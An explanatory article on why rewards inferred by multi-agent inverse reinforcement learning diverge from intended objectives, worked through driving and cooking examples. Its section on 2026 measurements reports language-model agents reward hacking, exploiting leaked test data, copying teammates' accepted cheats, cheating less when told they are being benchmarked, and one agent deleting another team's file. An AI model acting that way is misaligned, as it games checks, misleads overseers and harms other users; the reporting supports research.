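# Reward misspecification in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning: why learned objectives differ from the intended ones in general-sum games

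## Rewards, games and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve, from a record of the agent's behaviour. Engineers use them where people can easily demonstrate the right behaviour but cannot easily write down the reward, with driving as a standard example. Multi-agent IRL infers rewards for several agents who affect one another. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward engineers use to train an agent and the objective they intended. IRL is partly an attempt to solve this problem. But in games where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, the inferred rewards can reproduce the demonstrations and still be wrong about what the agents wanted.

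### One agent

A single car approaches a junction on an otherwise empty road. The *state* s is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's position and speed. In each time step, the driver takes an *action* a, which is to slow down, hold speed or speed up. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the driver receives a number, the *reward* R(s, a), and the state changes to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, together with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

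The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

and reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return. The *value* V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s onwards. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that.

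In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) test their algorithm on a simulated junction where the only rewards are 2 for arriving at the destination and −4 for a collision. With an illustrative discount factor of γ = 0.9, a car that rolls over the stop line and arrives at step 3 earns a return of 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46. If a full stop adds one step, the return falls to 2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.31. The rewards contain no term for speed, so only the discount factor gives the driver a reason to hurry.

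### Several agents

When there is a second car on the crossing road, the best action for one driver depends on what the other does. A *Markov game* models this situation. Each agent i has its own actions and its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is now the joint action of all n agents. In each state, the joint action also determines the probabilities of the next state. A joint policy π consists of one policy per agent, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all agents except i.

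If every agent has the same reward function, the game is fully cooperative, as when two vans from one firm score only if both parcels arrive. If two agents' rewards always add up to zero, the game is zero-sum and each can gain only what the other loses, as in a car chase. A *general-sum* game does not have to meet either condition. The four-car junction of Haynam and colleagues is an example. All the drivers want to avoid the −4, but they also compete for right of way because γ shrinks the reward of whoever crosses later.

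Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an even smaller version, the game of Chicken. Two drivers reach an intersection, and each chooses once whether to yield or go. In the table, car A's reward comes first.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

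In three of the four outcomes, the two drivers' rewards add up to zero. The game is not zero-sum only because of the crash, and avoiding the crash is the drivers' only motive for cooperating.

A's best choice depends on B's, so no policy is optimal on its own. Game theorists look instead for a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. Chicken has three. In two of them, one car goes and the other yields. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/10. Each driver's average return is then −0.1 whether they go or yield, so neither can gain by changing.

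The *Nash gap* measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium:

Gap(π) = max over i and πᵢ′ of [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected return, and πᵢ′ ranges over all the policies agent i could switch to. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In Chicken it is 1 when both drivers yield, because either driver could go and get +1 instead of 0. It is 9 when both go, because either could yield and lose 1 instead of 10. Fu and colleagues call this gap the regret. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi judge inferred rewards by taking a policy that is an equilibrium under those rewards and computing its gap under the true ones.

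The same game looks simpler from one driver's seat. Hold the other agents' policies fixed, and their actions become part of the environment, much like the weather. What remains for agent i is an ordinary single-agent problem, the *induced decision process*. Its reward and its transitions are averages over what the others may do:

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

T̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

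Both sums are over the others' possible actions a₋ᵢ. Suppose the other driver in Chicken goes one time in twenty. Going then earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45 on average and yielding earns −0.05, so going is optimal. If the other driver goes one time in five, going earns −1.2 and yielding earns −0.2, so yielding is optimal. The driver's own reward function Rᵢ is the same in both cases, and only the averaged reward R̄ᵢ differs. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's policy is optimal in that agent's induced process.

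Real demonstrators do not always pick the best action. A *Boltzmann* (or softmax) policy allows for this by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the choice settles on the best action. When every agent plays this way against others who do the same, they are at a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE):

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(β Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(β Q̄ᵢ(s, a′)), where Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

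The sum in the denominator runs over agent i's actions a′, and Q̄ᵢ is the Q-function averaged over the others' play. In Chicken with β = 1, each driver goes about 22% of the time in one such equilibrium (there can be several), compared with 10% in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise. In multi-step games, the Q-function in this formula usually also includes a small bonus for future randomness. Haynam and colleagues write λ for β, while Freihaut and Ramponi write λ for 1/β, so a large λ means precise play in the first paper and noisy play in the second.

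### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning, like the discussion so far, starts with rewards and derives behaviour from them. It assumes that a designer knows or can specify the reward, and *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) cites this assumption as the motive for studying the inverse problem.

For one agent, the inverse problem starts with a decision process without its reward function and the policy of a demonstrator, called the expert. The task is to find the reward functions R under which that policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return under R. The set of all these functions is the *feasible reward set*. It always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, because that reward makes all policies equally good. An algorithm therefore needs another rule for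 choosing among the candidates. In practice it also has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a finite number of recorded runs.

With several agents, equilibrium takes the place of optimality. Given a Markov game without rewards and an observed joint policy πᴱ, the task is to find reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ such that, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ,

Vᵢ(s; πᴱ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, πᴱ₋ᵢ).

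In a fully cooperative game, one shared reward is enough. For this case, *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the joint policy to be optimal, meaning that even a change by all the agents together could not raise the return. This is stricter than requiring a Nash equilibrium. If two agents each earn 1 when both turn left, 2 when both turn right and nothing otherwise, turning left together is an equilibrium, even though turning right together would earn both more. A general-sum game needs a separate reward function for each agent. Haynam and colleagues therefore record which agent took each action, since vehicles with different routes may have different aims.

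Suppose the recordings from Chicken always show car A going and car B yielding. The inequality then requires that A do at least as well by going as by yielding when B yields, and that B do at least as well by yielding as by going when A goes. It places no constraint on A's rewards when B goes, which is why one observed equilibrium fits many different games.

### Intended objective, true reward, learned reward

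"Objective" can refer to three things here. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants the agents to achieve. The *true reward* is the reward function the demonstrators act on. The *learned reward* is the function an inference algorithm returns. An IRL algorithm is designed to recover the true reward, and the intended objective affects the result only through the designer's choice of demonstrators and assumptions.

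The intended objective need not exist as a formula. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats it as a designer's preferences over what a separate learning agent does, and allows for a designer who observes more than the agent can. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that even a reward the designer has written out is only evidence of those preferences. A company may also change its mind about what it wants. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall* concerns a "rolling stop" function that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla built this feature in, without inferring it from drivers, and later decided that it was a safety defect.

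The intended objective can differ from the true reward before any algorithm runs. For example, a designer may want cars to stop fully at stop signs, as traffic law requires, but use human drivers as demonstrators. In *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of driving and type 1 diabetes, 1,140 of 3,004 recorded stop-sign encounters were full stops. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* counted 960 full stops out of 2,596. Of the other 1,636, all but 12 were rolling stops, in which the driver slowed but did not halt. Neither sample represents drivers in general. Any single failure to stop fully could be a slip, but slips are a poor explanation when it happens in more than six in ten encounters. More likely, many of these drivers care about not hitting anyone and put little weight on the full stop itself.

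The junction rewards from earlier produce the same behaviour. With γ = 0.9, a full stop lowers the return by about 0.15. If rolling through risks a collision at step 2, worth −4 × 0.9² = −3.24, and stopping removes that risk, then rolling is better whenever the chance of a collision is below about 3%. An algorithm that recovered these drivers' reward perfectly would assign +2 to arriving, −4 to colliding and nothing to the stop line, so a car trained on that reward would still roll through.

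Learned and intended objectives can differ even when no one breaks a rule. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe a navigation app that recommends routes to coordinate traffic. A busy driver who gets a long route has a reason to ignore it. Anyone who inferred rewards from the routes such drivers took would learn what suits each driver rather than what the app's designer wanted for the road network.

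Inference can also introduce error between the true reward and the learned reward. Suppose the drivers share the designer's objective completely, but every recording comes from an empty junction. A reward with a penalty for collisions and a reward without one explain those recordings equally well, so the algorithm may return the one without the penalty.

These errors can offset each other. Suppose the designer wants drivers to stop fully, but the recorded drivers did so only because the cross traffic was heavy. An algorithm might wrongly infer that they prefer full stops. The learned reward would then misrepresent the drivers but be closer to what the designer wanted.

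Most of the precise measurements compare the true reward with the learned one, because researchers can calculate the difference when they build the demonstrators themselves. Haynam and colleagues used simulated experts and compared the learned rewards with the known rewards of each environment. Such a test cannot show whether +2 and −4 were the right rewards for a real junction.

When a driving model misses a stop, the failure alone does not show why. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested two models that turn camera images and navigation commands into a planned path. At stop signs, one stopped before the line in 10% of tests and the other in none. After further training on demonstrations from a rule-based driver that met the stopping requirement, the rates rose to 89.7% and 66.7%. That training used no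 inferred reward. The low starting rates could mean that the models had copied rolling stops from human drivers or had seen too few stop signs to learn from. Luo and colleagues discuss detection rather than cause, and point out that failures at a required behaviour stay hidden when the available data contain no events that call for it.

*Drift* here means the gap that such errors leave between the learned reward and the intended objective. It doesn't require change over time, so a reward that an algorithm infers once and never updates can have drifted from the start.

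## Why hand-designed rewards produce unintended behaviour

The main alternative to inferring a reward is to write one by hand. A hand-written reward is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for an objective that is harder to write down. For example, a video site may want satisfied users but reward its recommender system for watch time. The designer checks that the proxy leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. A learning algorithm then searches through far more behaviours than the designer considered and keeps whichever scores highest. If some behaviour scores well on the proxy and badly on the intended objective, a thorough enough search will find it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

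*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as a weighted sum:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose a designer writes the reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how good the behaviour really is, s is a feature rewarded by mistake, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. If α = 0.8, an ordinary behaviour with q = 0.9 and s = 0.5 scores 0.82, and a strange one with q = 0.3 and s = 3 scores 0.84. A weak search that misses the strange behaviour settles on the ordinary one, and the reward looks fine. A stronger search finds the strange behaviour, which raises the reward by 0.02 but lowers q by 0.6.

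*Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes such mistakes to designers having wrong beliefs about the agent or failing to work out what it will do under a given reward.

### A controlled study

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote down both the proxy and the intended objective for four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID-19 policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each of nine proxies across these tasks and scored the agents on the intended objective, which they call the "true reward", although no demonstrator acts on it. They varied the strength of the search mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

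In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the trained policy controls some of them. The intended objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping can produce a higher average speed. In a hypothetical example, if 19 highway cars slow to 25 metres per second to let one car in at the same speed, the average is 25. If the ramp car stays put and never arrives while the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5.

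In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the intended objective. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. The five cases involved three of the four proxies that measured the wrong quantity and the only one that monitored too small an area, but only one of the four that measured the right quantities and weighted them wrongly.

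A proxy can fail like this even when it usually agrees with the objective. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and objective scores in three of the four settings where they measured it, all except the merging task. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

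### Measurements from 2026

Recent measurements mostly concern language-model agents that write code or run experiments, with an automated check as the proxy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

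Prasad, Anto and colleagues (*BAITBENCH*, 2026) asked agents to build predictive models and planted a shortcut in the data. In one task, records from the same user or device appeared in both the training data and the visible test, so an agent could look up much of the answer instead of predicting it. A hidden test used only new users or devices, where the lookup was useless. Across three tasks and seven agents, AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

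Closing the loopholes worked better in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), where changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 88% without lowering task success. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

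Rates of reward hacking now vary widely between models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, in December tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent in these tests, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was still using.

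A low cheating rate can also depend on whether the model knows that someone is measuring it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative experiments in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average. In one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The pattern in Pan and colleagues' experiments also does not clearly carry over to language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several benchmarks and finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often.

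Agents can also pick up reward hacking from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Models differed here too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

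### Shared and individual rewards

With several agents, the designer also has to decide which agents to reward for which outcomes. The tasks used by Haynam and colleagues include both shared and individual rewards. In a cooking game, every agent receives a reward of 10 when any agent delivers a soup, while each car at a junction receives its own reward.

Suppose two cooks share a cramped kitchen, and each soup is worth 10. If both cook, they get in each other's way and deliver one soup each. If only one passes ingredients, the other delivers three. If both pass ingredients, neither delivers any. The table shows their rewards, cook A's first, when each is rewarded only for their own deliveries.

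| | B cooks | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooks** | 10, 10 | 30, 0 |
| **A passes** | 0, 30 | 0, 0 |

Each agent gets a higher reward from cooking than from passing ingredients, whatever the other does, so both cook, block each other, and deliver two soups instead of three. If each agent's reward is instead the team's total, either one can raise its reward from 20 to 30 by switching to passing ingredients, so both agents cooking is no longer an equilibrium.

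A shared reward makes it hard to tell which agents contributed. Suppose cooks share a reward of 10 points for a single delivery, and one cook's help raises the chance of that delivery from 50% to 60%. The help adds 1 point on average, but each run scores either 0 or 10. The cook would need about 200 runs with the help and 200 without it before the gain reached two standard errors.

Sharing rewards also changes the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each player receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The same change is less helpful in Chicken, where the drivers' rewards add to zero in every outcome except the crash. With summed rewards, mutual yielding becomes an equilibrium, because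 neither driver gains by crossing.

### Shaping bonuses

Designers often add a *shaping bonus*, an extra reward for progress or good habits, to make learning easier. In a game, the bonus can change which joint policies are equilibria. Suppose a designer wants more courteous driving in Chicken and gives each driver a bonus of 2 for yielding.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
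| **A goes** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |

Yielding now earns a higher reward whatever the other driver does: 2 instead of 1 if the other yields, and 1 instead of −10 if the other goes. The three original equilibria disappear, and the only equilibrium is now for both drivers to yield, so nobody crosses. Any bonus above 1 has this effect.

If only car A gets the bonus of 2, A always yields and B's best response is to go. The equilibrium in which A goes and B yields disappears, although B's rewards have not changed.

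A smaller bonus has a less obvious effect. Suppose A gets 0.5 for yielding and B gets nothing extra. All the equilibria in which one car goes and the other yields survive, and so does one in which both drivers randomise. For A to be willing to randomise, going and yielding must pay A equally. If B goes with probability q, this requires

0.5 − q = (1 − q) − 10q

which gives q = 0.05. B now goes 5% of the time instead of 10%, while A still goes 10% of the time. The designer paid A to yield, and at this equilibrium only B became more cautious.

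One kind of bonus avoids these problems. The designer gives each state a number Φᵢ(s), called its *potential*, and pays agent i

Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦᵢ(s₁) − Φᵢ(s₀)) + γ(γΦᵢ(s₂) − Φᵢ(s₁)) + … = −Φᵢ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (If the run ends, its final state must have a potential of zero.) The total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and cannot affect what any agent gains by deviating.

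A designer could reward waiting at the line in this way by giving that state a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, a driver who stops immediately receives a reward of 1.8. Leaving the line one step later gives a reward of −2, which discounts to −1.8 and cancels the gain, so the driver has no lasting reason to wait.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria of any general-sum Markov game. Any other bonus on state changes can alter them in some games. But preserving the equilibria does not help agents reach a good one, and *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) points out that a fixed potential-based bonus may steer learning towards a less desirable equilibrium.

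Reward shaping also matters for inference, because researchers often use it to train their simulated demonstrators. In one task, Haynam and colleagues gave demonstrators a bonus for approaching gems that two agents must collect together. Unless such a bonus is potential-based, the demonstrators may learn an equilibrium of the shaped game that is not an equilibrium of the original game.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

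*Inverse reward design* proposes a way to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The written reward is therefore evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but much weaker evidence of what they want in others.

In their method, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many grass or dirt squares a robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w the weights they intended, and φ̃ the average features of the robot's behaviour under w̃ in the training environment. The probability of the intended weights is then

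P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) accounts for how well the other rewards available to the designer would have scored.

If the training maps contain grass and dirt but no lava, the lava feature is zero whatever reward the designer writes, so the lava weight drops out of both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w). If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the robot's posterior over the lava weight is the same as its prior, even if the written reward sets that weight to zero.

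The robot then plans cautiously by drawing several possible sets of weights and looking for a path that does well even under the least favourable set. Suppose the sampled lava weights are −10, 0 and 5, and crossing one lava square would save three steps, each with a reward of −1. In the worst case, crossing loses 10 to save 3, so the robot goes around, whereas it would have crossed if it had used the written weight of zero.

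In simulations with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that optimised the reward as written, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, which could misclassify lava as the target.

This caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones. The method also requires solving planning problems during inference, and it works poorly if no weighted sum of the chosen features comes close to the intended objective. Its model of designers' mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic biases. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by asking for a separate reward for each training environment and combining these rewards as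 independent evidence of the intended one. A designer who makes the same mistake in every environment would violate that independence assumption.

The formula is harder to apply to games because it depends on what behaviour a written reward produces, and in a game one set of rewards can produce several kinds. Under the original Chicken rewards, car A averages +1, −1 or −0.1, depending on which equilibrium the drivers reach. A designer may approve the rewards after seeing only one of these equilibria in testing. An engineer applying inverse reward design to a game would therefore also need a model of which equilibrium the designer expected.

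## How a reward is inferred from one demonstrator

In an example from Arora and Doshi (2021), IRL uses recordings of cars on freeway on-ramps to learn how a typical driver trades safety against speed when merging. Engineers first record the demonstrations and choose a model of how behaviour follows from reward, for example that drivers always take the best action, or that they usually do. An algorithm then searches for a reward under which this model would produce the recorded behaviour. Finally, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a new agent on that reward. The model of behaviour is an assumption about the demonstrators, and a wrong one can distort the inferred reward.

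Training the agent to copy the drivers' actions would be simpler, but an agent with the right reward can work out new actions on a ramp with a different layout, where copied ones are of little use. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, this requires finding the reward the drivers act on, not just one that fits the recordings.

### Feature matching

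One early approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the engineer, R(s, a) = w·f(s, a). The return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = expected value of f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose the features are arriving and colliding, and the demonstrator's discounted totals are 0.70 arrivals and 0.01 collisions. Under the junction weights of 2 and −4, the demonstrator earns a return of 1.36, as does any other policy with the same totals. If the true weights were 5 and −100, both policies would earn 2.5. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature totals therefore matches the demonstrator's return, even if it never finds the right weights.

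Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator over repeated rounds. In each round, it looks for the feature weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. It stops when the margin is small. Ge, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists simulated highway driving and four-legged walking among its uses. The guarantee covers only the features on the engineer's list. If the list leaves out full stops, a learner can match the demonstrator on arrivals and collisions and still roll through every stop sign.

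### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different policies can match the same features. Maximum-entropy IRL settles on the most random of them. In this model, the probability of a run τ grows exponentially with its reward:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ))

The product and the sum run over the time steps t. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the search as a maximum-likelihood problem: find the reward that maximises the average of log p(τ) over the recorded runs. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of this average with respect to w is

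(average features in the recordings) − (average features the model predicts)

so the search stops when the two agree. Maximum-entropy IRL is thus a form of feature matching that also gives every run a probability.

For example, the older drivers at stop signs stopped fully in 37% of encounters. Suppose the only feature is a full stop, with weight w, so that the model predicts a stop with probability exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)). At w = 0 the prediction is 50% and the gradient is 0.37 − 0.50 = −0.13. The algorithm lowers w until the prediction reaches 37%, at w ≈ −0.53, so the learned reward for a full stop is slightly negative. If every driver had stopped, w would have risen without limit, which is one reason practical algorithms also penalise large rewards.

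When transitions are partly random, weighting whole runs by their reward makes lucky outcomes more likely than the environment allows. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL avoids this by weighting actions instead:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This is the Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and a bonus for future randomness built into V. Researchers call these versions of Q and V *soft*.

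### Inverse soft Q-learning

The methods above are slow because each change to the reward calls for a new round of reinforcement learning to find out what policy it leads to. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove this inner loop by searching over Q-functions instead of rewards. A soft Q-function gives the policy directly through the formula above. Rearranging the equation for Q also gives the reward:

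R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The algorithm looks for the Q-function that maximises

Eᴰ[ φ(Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)) ] − (1 − γ) E₀[ V(s₀) ]

Eᴰ is an average over the demonstrator's states and actions, with later ones discounted, and E₀ is an average over starting states. The expression inside φ is the reward. One choice for φ is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which penalises large rewards, and α controls how strongly. The first term increases when demonstrated actions have high rewards, but the second decreases when any action has a high Q-value, so the algorithm can increase the objective only by raising the Q-values of demonstrated actions above those of their alternatives.

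Without the penalty, φ(x) = x and most of the V terms cancel, leaving Eᴰ[Q(s, a) − V(s)], the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. Two Q-functions that give the same policy then score the same, even if they correspond to different rewards, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

For example, a driver starts at a fork where the left road leads to a bridge and the right road to a tunnel. Both roads continue to the destination. Let γ = 0.9, and let the learned Q-values be 9 for turning left, 7.2 for turning right, 10 for driving on from the bridge and 8 for driving on from the tunnel. The reward is then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for turning left and 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0 for turning right. The rewards for driving on are 10 and 8, since nothing follows the destination. The policy turns left about 86% of the time.

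IQ-Learn imitates well from very little data. Given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL, an earlier method. On a simulated hopping robot, its learned rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues note that the learned rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so do not transfer easily to another environment. Multi-agent versions also have the problem that each agent's Q-function shifts as the others change their policies.

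### Several rewards behind one policy

Now subtract 9 from both Q-values at the fork, 10 from the one at the bridge and 8 from the one at the tunnel. The gap between left and right is still 1.8, so the policy is the same, but the rewards are different. They have undergone *potential shaping*, the same transformation that designers use for harmless bonuses:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

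Here Φ is 9 at the fork, 10 at the bridge, 8 at the tunnel and 0 at the destination.

| Action | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, turn left | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Fork, turn right | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 9 = −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Bridge, drive on | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Tunnel, drive on | 8 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 |

The return of the bridge route falls from 9 to 0 and that of the tunnel route from 7.2 to −1.8. Both fall by 9, so no number of recorded journeys could show which reward the driver has. If R is the true reward, IQ-Learn's penalty favours the wrong one here, because the values of R′ are smaller.

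If the algorithm assumes only that the driver acts optimally, the ambiguity is much greater. A reward of 0 everywhere fits the driver's behaviour, and so does a reward of 1 for whatever the driver does in each state and 0 for everything else. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

A model of noisy choice narrows the set. The all-zero reward predicts that the driver turns left half the time, so a rate of 86% rules it out. The rate also shows that left is better by 1.8, whereas a driver who always turned left would show only that left is better. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a noisy policy π with the noise level fixed as above, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

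R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for any function v of the state. One number per state is therefore free. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent probabilities. Setting v = 0 gives R(s, a) = log π(a | s), which is −0.15 for turning left and −1.95 for turning right. That reward fits perfectly, yet it is only a record of how often the driver took each action.

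### Moving to a new environment

An engineer who wants a good policy on the same roads can use either R or R′, because both lead to the bridge. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for most sources of data about rewards, the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is optimal as long as the environment stays fixed.

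Suppose instead that the bridge closes, and turning left now brings the car back to the fork. Under R, the best plan is to take the tunnel for a return of 7.2. But R′ is stored as a table of states and actions, so it still gives a reward of 0 for turning left and −1.8 for turning right, and a car trained on it turns left forever.

The reward of zero for turning left includes 0.9 × 10 for reaching the bridge, but turning left no longer leads there. An engineer who knew the potential could recalculate the reward as 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 per turn, or a discounted total of −9 if the car kept turning left forever, and the tunnel would again have the higher return. But the algorithm returns only the finished reward and cannot separate the potential from the rest.

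Rewards that depend on the next state are ambiguous in another way. Suppose the bridge is icy half the time. A reward of 10 for every crossing has the same average as a reward of 20 for dry crossings and 0 for icy ones, so both lead to the same behaviour. In a colder town where the bridge is always icy, the first gives 10 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average value in the new one.

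Fu, Luo and Levine tested the problem in a simulated maze. They learned rewards from an agent that reached its goal by going around one side of a wall, and then they moved the wall. Most of the learned rewards led new agents back along the old route, which was now blocked. The exception was the reward learned by their own method, AIRL, when it could depend only on the current state. In another test, on a four-legged robot with two legs disabled, training on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for copying the original policy.

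Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out R′, which treats left and right differently at the fork. The recordings then show that the bridge is worth 2 more than the tunnel, but not whether either is worth more than staying at the fork, because the driver never had the option to stay. The restriction can also be wrong. When Fu, Luo and Levine had AIRL imitate a simulated running robot in its original environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840. The true reward in that task may well depend on actions, for example through a penalty for effort.

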